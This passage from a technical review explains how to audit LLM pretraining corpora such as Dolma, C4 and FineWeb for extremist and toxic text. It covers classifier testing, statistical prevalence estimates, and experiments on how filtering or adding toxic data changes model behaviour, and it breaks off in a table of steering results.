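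Every post in the test came from an extremist forum, so the classifiers had to separate neo-fascist posts from other posts by members of the same communities. This is harder than separating them from recipes or product pages, so the share of false alarms would probably be lower on the web as a whole. But the test contained no newspaper articles about neo-Nazis or histories of fascism, the pages most likely to cause false alarms in a pretraining corpus.

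### Political leaning and extremism

Other classifiers measure political leaning. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) sampled 473,837 English documents from Dolma 3, a later version of Dolma. Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and Gemma's label was used when they disagreed. The final labels were left-leaning for 3.84% of the documents and right-leaning for 2.17%. Left-leaning documents also outnumbered right-leaning ones in the three other pretraining datasets the paper examined.

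The shares are approximate. On a set of human-labelled news articles, the two models found only 59% of the left-leaning articles but 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may undercount left-leaning text. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as left or right. This error rate must be much lower on ordinary web pages, since the models labelled only 6% of Dolma 3 as left or right, but some of that 6% is probably neutral text. A separate count of articles from left-leaning and right-leaning news outlets showed the same imbalance.

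The left-leaning and right-leaning shares measure political leaning, not extremism. Left-leaning documents often concerned minority rights, renewable energy and affordable housing, while right-leaning ones often concerned taxes, gun laws, Christianity and abortion. An editorial for lower taxes and an essay for a white ethnostate can both be labeled "right-leaning", even though only the essay advocates taking rights away from people because of their ethnicity. Jihadist propaganda may fit neither side, so the models could label it neutral, along with recipes and centrist editorials.

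A corpus could contain a great deal of extremism or almost none, whether or not its left-leaning and right-leaning text is balanced. Ceron and colleagues do not recommend balancing the two sides, and point out that giving every opinion an equal chance could extend to defences of Nazism. An auditor of extremism can still use a political-leaning classifier to find mainstream political pages, then test whether the extremism measure wrongly flags them.

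Ceron and colleagues also compared the positions that training documents took on eight policy issues with those of models trained on them. The average correlation was 0.88, but this does not show that a model acquired its positions from its own corpus. Positions in the four pretraining datasets correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's corpus almost as well.

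### Disagreement between filters

Stranisci and colleagues compared seven tools on Common Crawl sentences that mention people's gender or region of origin. Four were filters for training data: the list of obscene words that C4's builders used, a list of slurs, Dolma's filter and HateBERT. The other three were guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and the academic model MD-Judge.

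Three of the filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail, as measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement. The list of obscene words agreed more closely, with a kappa of about 0.50 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard but 0.25 for Llama Guard. The guardrails also differed from one another, partly because their developers had different harms in mind. Among sentences that no filter had flagged, most of Llama Guard's flags concerned intellectual property or privacy, while 23% of Qwen3Guard's concerned "politically sensitive" topics. Anyone using either guardrail to detect extremism would first have to separate out these categories.

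The tools also treated groups differently. The table gives the percentage of sentences about each group that each tool flagged:

| Tool | Cisgender people | Transgender people | Central Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obscene-word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Slur list | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma's filter | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
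| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guardrails over-flag marginalised groups. Their figures support this for the guardrails and the list of obscene words, but Dolma's filter and the slur list flagged mentions of transgender and Central American people slightly or much less often than other mentions. HateBERT flagged almost nothing because Stranisci and colleagues used its default threshold. Mendu and colleagues had to lower the threshold to 0.05, and HateBERT still found only 29% of the pages that their prompt had labelled Toxic.

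The percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so the 99.3% figure does not mean that the list would remove nearly every sentence about Central Americans. The subject of the pages may also explain part of the gap. Many of the study's examples are advertisements for sexual services, and if such pages often mention a woman's nationality, a list of sexual words will flag sentences about that nationality more often. To separate the effect of subject from that of nationality, researchers would have to compare flag rates within one subject, such as news or health.

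Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and said whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the tools disagreed, so the sample contains fewer clear cases than a whole corpus does, and these percentages are not corpus-wide error rates. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but their kappa was only 0.46, because two people who keep almost everything will often agree by chance.

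The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, rather than judging only whether it was harmful. They sometimes recommended keeping an escort advertisement because removing it would make sex workers less visible. They wanted to keep the sentence about Democrats and foreign voters as a political viewpoint, but an auditor of borderline text might reasonably want a classifier to flag it even if nobody deletes it. The study is good evidence that filters often flag text people would keep, but it did not test how well any of the filters detects extremism.

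### Testing a classifier before use

An auditor can avoid most of these problems by testing the classifier on pages like those in the corpus. At least two people should label the test pages under the written definition, without seeing the classifier's output. They should find extremist pages in several ways, such as searching known sites, reading random pages and following links. If another classifier selects all the pages, the test will leave out whatever that classifier misses.

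The auditor should also keep whole websites out of the training data and the prompt examples. If pages from the same forum appear in both training and testing, a classifier can score well by recognising the forum's vocabulary. The test set needs to vary in four ways:

| Feature | Pages to include | Error the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ideology | White nationalist, jihadist, incel and other extremist pages, scored separately | The classifier knows only one movement's vocabulary |
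| Language | Pages originally written in each language of the corpus | Good results in English hide poor ones elsewhere |
| Length | Short posts, essays and long pages with the extremist passage at the start, middle or end | The classifier misses text beyond its limit or loses the context |
| Genre | Manifestos, polite essays and forum threads, along with news, scholarship, rebuttals, ordinary partisan opinion and friendly swearing | The classifier mistakes a page's subject or tone for promotion |

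About 60 extremist pages per group are enough to estimate a recall of 80% to within 10 percentage points, and about 250 are enough to estimate it to within 5. The sample doesn't need to cover every combination of ideology, language, length and genre, but each ideology should appear in more than one genre. Otherwise, a poor result on jihadist text might be due to the classifier's difficulty with long magazine articles rather than with the ideology.

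Measuring a classifier's false alarm rate takes a large sample of harmless pages, because extremist text is so rare that even a tiny error rate matters. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 randomly chosen harmless pages, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. The auditor needs to measure the rate separately for news reports, histories and pages about minority groups, because a random sample will contain few of them.

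The auditor should choose the threshold or prompt wording on one set of pages, then run the final test once on another. The results should list precision, recall and the false alarm rate for each group, and how often the classifier refused to answer. They should also give the exact model version, prompt and threshold, since changing any of them requires a new test. If the classifier is an online service, the auditor should save its score for every page, because the company may change the model or, as with Perspective, shut it down.

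## Estimating how much extremist text a corpus holds

Auditors want to know how many documents in a corpus are extremist, but a classifier only counts the documents it flags. Nikolaev and Mattheis tried to estimate the first number from the second in their August 2026 audit of Dolma, which combined four classifiers, an automatic recheck and an expert's reading.

### The Dolma audit

Three trillion tokens are too many to classify, so the estimate uses 200,000 documents drawn by reservoir sampling. The program reads the corpus once. It keeps the first 200,000 documents, then gives the *i*th document a 200,000/*i* chance of replacing a randomly chosen one in the sample. Every document has the same chance of being in the final sample, and the method works even when the size of the corpus is not known in advance.

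Four open models then labelled the whole sample: Meta's Llama 3.3, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3.5, and Google's Gemma 4. Each model received one definition of extremism (the UK government's, Berger's or Schmid's) and one document, and answered only yes or no. A combined prompt gave all three definitions and asked whether the document met any of them. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then rechecked every flagged document, always with the combined definition. The table gives the number of documents each model flagged, with the number GPT-4o mini confirmed in brackets:

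| Model | UK | Berger | Schmid | Combined | Confirmed (combined) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 587 (225) | 1,356 (286) | 1,058 (241) | 1,262 (280) | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 519 (221) | 373 (189) | 680 (233) | 986 (274) | 28% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 315 (195) | 367 (208) | 329 (193) | 526 (241) | 46% |
| Gemma 4 | 195 (150) | 301 (176) | 205 (157) | 390 (217) | 56% |

On the same 200,000 documents, the number of flags ranges from 195 to 1,356, a factor of seven. The confirmed counts vary less, from 150 to 286, partly because a single model, GPT-4o mini, did all the confirming. It used the combined definition, so a text it confirmed in the UK column does not necessarily meet the UK definition.

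The combined prompt, which contained all three definitions, also served as a consistency check. It should flag more documents than any single definition does, including nearly all the documents that each definition flags alone. Llama 3.3 instead flagged fewer documents with the combined prompt than with Berger's definition alone, and it no longer flagged a third of the documents (450 of 1,356) that it had flagged under Berger's definition.

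The other models did better, losing on average 3% (Qwen 2.5), 10% (Qwen 3.5) and 11% (Gemma 4) of their single-definition documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis give the 3% figure for Qwen 3.5, but the counts in their table show that it belongs to Qwen 2.5. The error matters because they recommend Qwen 3.5 for its balance of consistency and precision. By their counts, it is hardly more consistent than Gemma 4, though it found more documents that GPT-4o mini confirmed. The check can't show whether a model is right, because a model that applies a mistaken idea of extremism consistently will still pass.

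For the last stage, they drew thirty texts that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed, ten for each definition. Mattheis read them three times on different days:

| Expert's judgement | UK | Berger | Schmid | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist | 5 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Hate speech with no extremist narrative | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Neither, or unclear | 5 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Two models had agreed that all thirty texts were extremist, but the expert put nearly half of them in neither class. Of the ten texts the expert judged extremist, nine were right-wing and one was left-wing. Two of the right-wing texts openly called for violence.

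The UK definition looks the most accurate, but chance alone would produce a gap as large as 5 to 2 about one time in three. Of the 150 confirmed UK texts, 128 are also among Berger's 176. If half the UK texts are extremist, at least 53 of Berger's (30%) must be too, compared with the 20% the sample suggests.

For the same reason, the absence of jihadist texts from the thirty is only weak evidence that such texts are rare. Even if they made up a tenth of all the confirmed texts, a random thirty would contain none about 4% of the time. The audit therefore can't rule out about 20 jihadist texts among Gemma's 217, which would correspond to about 500,000 in Dolma.

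### From thirty texts to the whole corpus

Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that about half the documents that pass both automatic stages are extremist or hateful. That makes about 100 in the sample, or 1 in 2,000. At that rate, Dolma's roughly 5 billion non-code documents would include 2.5 million. To allow for a possible tenfold overcount, they claim only "hundreds of thousands".

Their estimate includes hate speech, so the figure for extremist text alone is lower. The next table applies the expert's results to the 217 documents that passed both stages with Gemma 4 and the combined prompt. The 95% intervals (calculated by Wilson's method, which suits small samples) cover only the uncertainty from reading thirty texts:

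| What counts | Of 30 texts | In the sample | 95% interval | Share | In 5 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist text | 10 | 72 | 42–111 | 1 in 2,800 | 1.8 million |
| Extremist text and hate speech | 16 | 116 | 78–151 | 1 in 1,700 | 2.9 million |
| Both, plus texts of unknown context | 20 | 145 | 106–175 | 1 in 1,400 | 3.6 million |

These figures are approximate because the thirty texts were drawn from the three single-definition sets, not at random from the 217. A text that met all three definitions was about three times as likely to reach the expert as a text that met only one. The published overlaps imply that 200 to 215 confirmed texts met at least one definition and that 113 to 128 of those met all three. If texts that met all three are more often extremist than the others, the estimates are too high.

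The expert stage alone can move the combined estimate by about a third, while drawing a different 200,000 documents would change the count of 217 by only about 13% either way. Nikolaev and Mattheis nevertheless name sampling variance as one of their two main limitations, because extremist documents are so rare. Reading all 217 texts would remove the uncertainty from the expert stage but would take about seven times the work. A second reader would also help, because the intervals assume that the expert's labels are correct, and annotators of extremist text often disagree.

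The scaled-up estimate also depends on the version of Dolma. The 5 billion figure matches the first release, from August 2023, which had 5.245 billion documents according to Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI. Ai2's dataset page lists 236 million of those as code. Version 1.6, which Soldaini and colleagues describe, has 4.157 billion documents other than code, so a rate of 1 in 2,000 would give 2.1 million extremist documents. The share of extremist text may also differ between versions, because the first release removed text that scored above 0.6 for hate, while version 1.6 removed sentences that scored above 0.4.

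### False alarms and the base rate

Most auditors can't afford an expert, so they report the share of documents that a classifier flags. The earlier sample had 200,000 documents, 100 of them extremist. A better classifier, with the same 80% recall but a specificity of 99.9% instead of 99%, would still flag about 200 harmless documents along with 80 extremist ones. About seven in ten flags would be wrong, and the flagged share of 0.14% would be nearly three times the true share of 0.05%.

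The flagged share can be too low as well as too high. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, study language models that grade other models' answers, which raises the same statistical problem. They show that false alarms outnumber misses when the true share is below (1 − *S*)/(2 − *S* − *R*), where *S* is specificity and *R* is recall. In the example, that value is 0.5%, so the classifier would overstate the prevalence of any rarer class and understate that of any more common one.

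If an auditor knows the classifier's error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests can correct the flagged share. The flagged share *q* has two parts, the extremist documents the classifier finds and the harmless ones it wrongly flags, so *q* = *R* × *p* + (1 − *S*) × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the true prevalence. Solving for *p* gives:

*p* = (*q* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1)

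In the example, this is (0.0014 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1), which is 0.05%, or 100 documents.

Because *q* and the false alarm rate are both tiny and nearly equal, a small error in either one has a large effect on the difference. If the auditor had measured specificity as 99.95%, the formula would give 225 documents instead of 100. At 99.85%, it would give −25. Errors in recall matter much less. If the auditor had measured recall as 70% instead of 80%, the formula would give 114.

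*A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative whenever the flagged share is below the false alarm rate. A common remedy is to report zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does when comparing reviewers' comments. Such a zero doesn't show that a corpus is clean, because no formula can recover cases from a classifier that flags none of them. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automatic checker flagged nothing in one batch of conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in it.

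The formula of Lee and colleagues for the variance of the corrected estimate shows where the auditor's labelling effort should go:

variance = [*q*(1 − *q*)/*n* + (1 − *p*)² × *S*(1 − *S*)/*m*₀ + *p*² × *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / (*R* + *S* − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of documents in the sample, *m*₀ is the number of harmless documents used to measure specificity, and *m*₁ is the number of extremist documents used to measure recall. When *p* is 0.0005, the recall term is multiplied by 0.00000025, while the specificity term is barely reduced. If the auditor tests the classifier on 3,000 harmless documents and 100 extremist ones, the specificity term accounts for about 98% of the variance, and the estimate becomes 100 documents plus or minus 286. To estimate the number of false alarms to within 20 documents, the auditor would have to label about 384,000 harmless documents by hand, which is more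 than the sample contains.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends checking *R* + *S* − 1, known as Youden's *J*, before trusting a correction. The variance of the corrected figure grows as 1/*J*², and when *J* is low that figure can be further from the truth than the raw one. This check is sensible for grading answers, where the true share may be anywhere between 0 and 100%, but it isn't enough for extremist text. The classifier in the example has a *J* of about 0.8, well above most of those in Fiedler's case study, and the correction still fails because extremist text is so rare.

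An early COVID-19 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, had the same problem in a milder form. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* reports that the survey's revised estimate of unweighted prevalence was 1.2%, while one reanalysis gave a range of 0 to 2.1%. The test's specificity was probably between 98.8% and 99.8%, so false positives alone could have produced positive results in 0.2 to 1.2% of people. The problem is worse in Dolma because extremist documents there are more than twenty times rarer than antibodies were in that survey.

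### Error rates from other pages

The correction also assumes that the classifier's error rates are the same in the corpus as in the test. Lee and colleagues show that, if this assumption holds, their estimate stays unbiased even when the test set has a different mix of right and wrong answers. Fiedler found that the assumption can fail. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, its *J* was 0.38 for answers from one model and 0.09 for answers from another. In another comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look worse, and the interval excluded the true value.

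A classifier's false alarm rate also varies between corpora. A hypothetical classifier might wrongly flag 2% of news reports and scholarship on harmful subjects but only 0.05% of other harmless pages. Mendu and colleagues report that such topical pages make up 3.4% of Common Crawl and 10.6% of FineWeb, so the classifier's false alarm rate would be about 0.12% on Common Crawl and about 0.26% on FineWeb. An auditor who measured specificity on one corpus and applied it to the other could misestimate the prevalence of extremist text by far more than the prevalence itself.

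The test set that Mendu and colleagues built shows how large the error can get. For ideological harm, their prompt's precision and recall imply about seven false alarms on the 441 test pages that were not Toxic in that category, or 1.6%. But on a million random Common Crawl pages, the prompt flagged only 0.24% in total for that category. Correcting that share with the test's error rates gives a prevalence of −2.5%. The test pages were hard cases, chosen because they touched on harmful subjects, so the false alarm rate on them is weak evidence of the rate on random pages.

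The share of documents a classifier flags limits how high its false positive rate can be. *Analysis of the specificity of a COVID-19 antigen test* used this reasoning for mass testing in Slovakia. If every positive result were false, the false positive rate would equal the share of positives, so the actual rate cannot be much higher than that. Gemma 4 flagged 390 of 200,000 documents with the combined prompt, so its specificity on Dolma is at least about 99.8%. Llama 3.3's is at least about 99.4%. However, an auditor can't use these minimums in the correction, because they are calculated as if no document were extremist, and the corrected estimate would always be zero.

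It is safer to measure precision directly by reading a random sample of the flagged documents from the same corpus. The number of extremist documents is then:

flagged documents × precision / recall

Nikolaev and Mattheis did essentially this, but without dividing by recall, which they did not know. They needed thirty readings instead of hundreds of thousands because most of their flagged documents were extremist or close to it. If their two automatic stages together had a recall of 60%, the estimate for extremist text and hate speech would rise from 116 documents to 193.

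An interval should include the uncertainty in the classifier's precision and recall as well as in the sample. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark that measures authoritarian attitudes in language models, does this by bootstrapping. It repeatedly resamples both the models' answers and the human-labelled answers used to measure the classifier's errors, and recalculates the corrected share each time. The spread of the results gives the interval. If many documents come from the same website, the bootstrap should resample whole websites, because the classifier tends to get pages from one site right or wrong together.

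### Looking for missed documents

Nikolaev and Mattheis call their estimate a lower bound because they did not recheck the documents that the models rejected. Their table shows that Gemma 4 missed some extremist documents. GPT-4o mini confirmed 280 of the documents that Llama 3.3 flagged with the combined prompt and 217 of those that Gemma flagged, so at least 63 of the 280 were not among the 217. GPT-4o mini may also have wrongly rejected some of the other 173 documents that Gemma flagged.

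They explain that a small random sample of the rejected documents would be unlikely to help, and the arithmetic supports this. If a share *r* of the rejected documents is extremist, the chance of finding none in a random *n* of them is about e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* is 3. An auditor who reads *n* documents and finds none can therefore be 95% confident that the true share is below 3/*n*, a result known as the "rule of three". Reading 6,000 rejected documents without finding any would put the upper limit on the missed share at 1 in 2,000. That still allows about 100 missed documents in the audit's full sample, as many as the audit found. At a minute per document, the reading would take 100 hours, and lowering that limit to 10 missed documents would take 1,000 hours.

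Sampling by classifier score is cheaper. The auditor sorts the rejected documents into bands by how close they came to the threshold, and reads a larger share of the bands most likely to contain extremist text. To estimate the total, the auditor multiplies the share found in each band by the size of the band. An invented example:

| Band | Documents | Read | Extremist | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
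| High score | 2,000 | 500 | 10 | 40 |
| Medium score | 18,000 | 900 | 2 | 40 |
| Low score | 180,000 | 600 | 0 | 0 |

The auditor reads 2,000 documents and finds 12 extremist ones. A simple random sample of the same size would probably have contained one or none. The low band is still uncertain, since finding none in 600 documents is consistent with up to 900 among the band's 180,000. Sampling by score gives a much better estimate if the scores are informative, but it can't rule out many extremist documents that the classifier scores very low, such as those written in an unfamiliar code.

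Models that answer only yes or no give no scores, but the auditor can group documents into bands by how the models disagree. In the Dolma audit, the 173 documents that GPT-4o mini rejected would form one band, and the 872 or more that Llama 3.3 flagged but Gemma 4 did not would form another. A deliberately broad prompt, like the one Mendu and colleagues used to find candidates for their test set, can also separate documents into bands. The auditor could concentrate on the pages it selects and read a smaller sample of the rest.

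The overlap between two classifiers gives another rough estimate. If 180 of Gemma's 217 confirmed texts were also among Qwen 3.5's 241, Qwen would have found 83% of Gemma's texts. If Qwen also found 83% of all the extremist texts in the sample, its 241 would imply a total of about 290. This estimate would probably be too low, because two language models tend to miss the same polite or coded documents. Nikolaev and Mattheis report the overlap between definitions but not between models, so readers cannot make this calculation from the published table.

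### Harmful pages in Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb

Mendu and colleagues used a far larger sample and no expert check. They ran their GPT-4o prompt on a million pages from each of three corpora and reported the share in each class. A page can fall under more than one harm:

| Harm | Common Crawl: Toxic | Common Crawl: Topical | C4: Toxic | C4: Topical | FineWeb: Toxic | FineWeb: Topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
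| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 3.5% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 0.6% | 2.1% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.9% | 2.4% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Any of the five | 4.1% | 3.4% | 2.1% | 6.8% | 3.9% | 10.6% |

C4 has half as much Toxic text as Common Crawl, but nearly all of the difference is sexual content. Toxic ideological pages make up a larger share of C4 and FineWeb, which are filtered, than of Common Crawl, which is not. Filtering can raise this share by removing other kinds of pages. Mendu and colleagues found that Common Crawl has relatively more shopping pages, which the quality filters for C4 and FineWeb remove. If a filter discards half of a corpus and none of the discarded pages is ideological, the share of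 ideological pages doubles.

False alarms may explain some of the increase. For ideological harm, all three corpora have about 0.3 Toxic pages for every Topical one. The ratio would be that steady if quality filters kept both kinds of page equally often, or if the prompt mislabelled a fixed share of Topical pages as Toxic. Someone would have to read a few hundred flagged pages from each corpus to find out which is happening.

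With a million pages, the random error in a share of 0.2% is only about 0.01 percentage points, so the differences between the corpora are not due to chance. But the shares are not corrected for the prompt's classification errors, which a larger sample would not reduce. The prompt misses some Toxic pages and wrongly flags some harmless ones, and the published tests do not show which error is larger on ordinary web text.

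### Why published figures differ

At face value, 0.5% of C4 pages are Toxic for ideological harm, while 0.05% of Dolma documents are extremist or hateful. Luccioni and Viviano's detectors flagged 4 to 6% of Common Crawl pages for hate speech. Corpora that share so much source text are unlikely to differ a hundredfold, so most of the gap must come from differences in the auditors' methods.

Estimates differ partly because they define the content differently. The ideological category is much broader than extremism, and a hate-speech detector may flag any slur. In the Dolma audit, counting hate speech along with extremist text raises the estimate by 60% for the same documents and the same reader.

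The choice of classifier matters at least as much. With Berger's definition, Llama 3.3 flagged 1,356 documents and Gemma 4 flagged 301. Later checks also cut the estimate by more than two-thirds. Gemma 4 flagged 0.195% of the sample with the combined prompt, GPT-4o mini's recheck reduced this to 0.109%, and the expert's reading reduced it to 0.058%.

The measured share of extremist documents also depends on what counts as a document. Soldaini and colleagues tested three ways of turning Reddit threads into training text and chose to make every post and comment a separate document. If one comment in a thread of 100 is extremist, 1% of the thread's documents are extremist under that choice, but the share would be 100% if the whole thread were a single document.

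Corpora also differ in content. For Dolma's Reddit section, Soldaini and colleagues excluded 26,123 banned or adult communities, along with comments that had fewer than three votes. These exclusions probably removed a good deal of hateful text before the audit began, but the published figures are not enough to conclude that Dolma is cleaner than C4. A fair comparison would apply the same prompts and recheck to random samples from both corpora and have the same readers review them.

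### Tokens and repeated sources

All these figures count documents, but a model trains on tokens. An auditor can convert a share of documents into a share of tokens by multiplying it by the average length of an extremist document and dividing by the average length of all documents. Dolma's documents average about 700 tokens, but Reddit posts average about 240, research papers about 1,800 and books more than 100,000. The texts Mattheis read ranged from a paragraph to about four pages.

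If 1 in 2,000 documents in Dolma is extremist and those documents are of average length, they contain about 1.5 billion tokens. If they are twice as long as average, they contain about 3 billion. A simple random sample of documents contains few very long ones, so an auditor estimating tokens should sample in proportion to length or report books and papers separately. For a long thread with one extremist comment, the auditor should count only the tokens in that comment, or the estimate will include everyone else's posts.

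The published files may also differ from the data a model is trained on, because builders repeat some sources and use only part of others. Soldaini and colleagues' software repeats a source by reading the same files again, so the extra copies do not appear in the corpus that an auditor downloads. Ai2's *OLMo 1.7–7B* describes a version of Dolma with 2.3 trillion tokens, of which the recommended training mixture uses 1.7 trillion.

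Suppose a corpus has 900 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.05% is extremist, and 100 billion tokens of books and encyclopedias with none. Extremist text makes up 0.045% of the corpus. If the builder trains on half the web text once and all the books and encyclopedias twice, the extremist share of the training data falls to 0.035%. If the builder instead repeats a forum with a lot of extremist text, the share rises. An auditor therefore needs an estimate for each source and the proportions in which the builder mixed them.

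### What a reported estimate must state

Readers can compare or recalculate an estimate only if the auditor publishes enough detail. A report should state:

- the full definition or prompt, with separate counts for extremist text, hate speech, borderline text and texts of unknown context;
- the unit, including how the builder divided forum threads into documents;
- the name and version of the corpus, the filters its builder had already applied, and any sources the sample leaves out;
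- the size of the sample and how the auditor drew it;
- each classifier's version, threshold and test results, and the kinds of page in the test;
- the number of flagged documents people read, how the auditor chose them, and how often the readers agreed;
- the raw flagged share next to the corrected one, with an interval and a list of the errors it includes;
- the number of rejected documents people read, or a plain statement that the figure is a lower bound;
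- the share of tokens for each source, and how many times the model trained on that source.

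## What removing toxic text does to a model

A prevalence estimate shows how much text a filter would have to remove, but not how removing it would change the model's behaviour. Removal could affect how often the model produces extremist text without being asked, how much it knows about extremist movements, and how well it can recognise their writing and argue against them.

These four outcomes can change separately. A model might correctly label a post as antisemitic but fail to identify the conspiracy theory it repeats. It might also explain the theory accurately but write a weak reply to it. Almost all experiments so far concern toxicity rather than extremism, and they mainly measure output and recognition.

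### Toxicity filters in 2023

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, removed toxic documents from C4 and the Pile, another public corpus, and trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter model on each filtered version. They scored each document with Perspective API and removed those above a cut-off, which ranged from 0.95, which removes only the most toxic text, to 0.3. They also tested filtering with C4's list of obscene words and an "inverse" filter that removes the least toxic documents.

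To measure recognition, they trained each model further on labelled examples and then tested it on four sets of statements. Two of these were rounds of DynaHate, a collection of adversarial examples, which are meant to fool classifiers. To measure toxic output, they gave the models prompts and counted the continuations that Perspective scored as highly toxic. The table shows the average change relative to a model trained on all of C4:

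| Text removed from C4 | Data kept | Recognition | Toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic documents (below 0.06) | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| Above 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0.0% |
| Above 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Above 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |
| Pages with a listed word | 78.6% | −1.8% | −25.6% |

The strictest filter halved toxic output but also made the model worse at recognising toxicity. Most of that loss was on DynaHate, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 in one round and from 84.2 to 75.6 in the other. Scores on the other two tests fell by less than two points. If the same holds for extremist text, filtering would most weaken a model's ability to recognise posts written to get past moderators.

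The loss seems to depend more on the kind of text removed than on the amount. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data, but when a separate quality filter removed 54% of C4, recognition rose by 1.8%.

The small changes in the table are unreliable because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. They report two sets of scores for unfiltered C4 that differ by 1.9 points on one test, so the 0.7% drop at the loosest setting may be noise. The drop at the strictest setting is less likely to be noise, especially since recognition also declined steadily, by up to 2.7%, when they filtered the Pile.

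The fall in toxic output may be smaller than it looks, because Perspective was used both to select the documents for removal and to score the model's output. A model that expressed the same hostility in words Perspective misses would get a better score.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritize a model's ability to recognize toxic text when pretraining it, since later methods can curb toxic output. They did not test the two steps together.

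### Adding 4chan text to a clean corpus

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the effect of toxic text by adding it instead of removing it. They trained versions of OLMo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan's /pol/ board, which *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) describes as notorious for racist, sexist and often obscene remarks. The 4chan share rose from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models at each step from different random starting points.

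The recognition test used statements from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection of hateful and harmless statements about 13 demographic groups. Each prompt contained four worked examples, and the model answered yes or no. Recognition improved consistently as the share of 4chan text increased.

Because the amount of C4 stayed the same, the models with more 4chan text also trained on more text overall, from 20.1 billion tokens at the bottom of the range to 25.7 billion at the top. The extra training could explain part of the improvement in recognition, though it is less likely to explain why the models also became more toxic. Li and colleagues compared models at equal token counts only on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. Scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so none of the models did much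 better than chance.

The researchers then used 8,960 ToxiGen statements to fit a linear probe to each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. A linear probe is a simple classifier, which here tries to predict from a head's activity whether a text is toxic. On average, the probes were only about one percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the model trained with none, but the 4chan model had more heads with unusually high accuracy. Those heads matter because the researchers next change the activity of a few heads to make the model less toxic.

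### Why a separate concept may be easier to suppress

A language model represents far more concepts than its internal state has dimensions. If each concept corresponds to a direction in that state, some directions must overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Here *v*ᵢ is a vector of length one in the direction of concept *i*. The value is 0 if the concept is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it lies on the same line as another.

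If the directions for toxicity and religion overlap by 0.8, changing the model's state by one unit along the toxicity direction also changes it by 0.8 units along the religion direction, so trying to suppress insults disrupts what the model writes about churches. With an overlap of 0.2, the same change would disrupt that writing much less.

Li and colleagues trained tiny models on artificial sequences to test whether more data reduces entanglement. Each model had to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. For *N* patterns in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap is at least √((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1) × *M*)), which is 0.43 here. In practice, the average was about 0.8. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, but their entanglement fell towards the average as the researchers added examples.

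By analogy, a model trained on little toxic text may represent toxicity along a direction that it shares with more common concepts. The evidence for this in OLMo is indirect because the researchers measured probe accuracy instead of entanglement. A probe can detect toxicity accurately even if its direction overlaps with that of another concept.

### Results after steering and further training

Steering changes a model's internal activity while it writes. Li and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 heads away from toxicity at three strengths. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100 on 3,000 prompts from ToxiGen and 3,000 from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished sentences that tend to draw toxic continuations. The last column gives the model's loss on ordinary web text, where a higher number means worse predictions:

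| Training data and treatment | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 only, untreated | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
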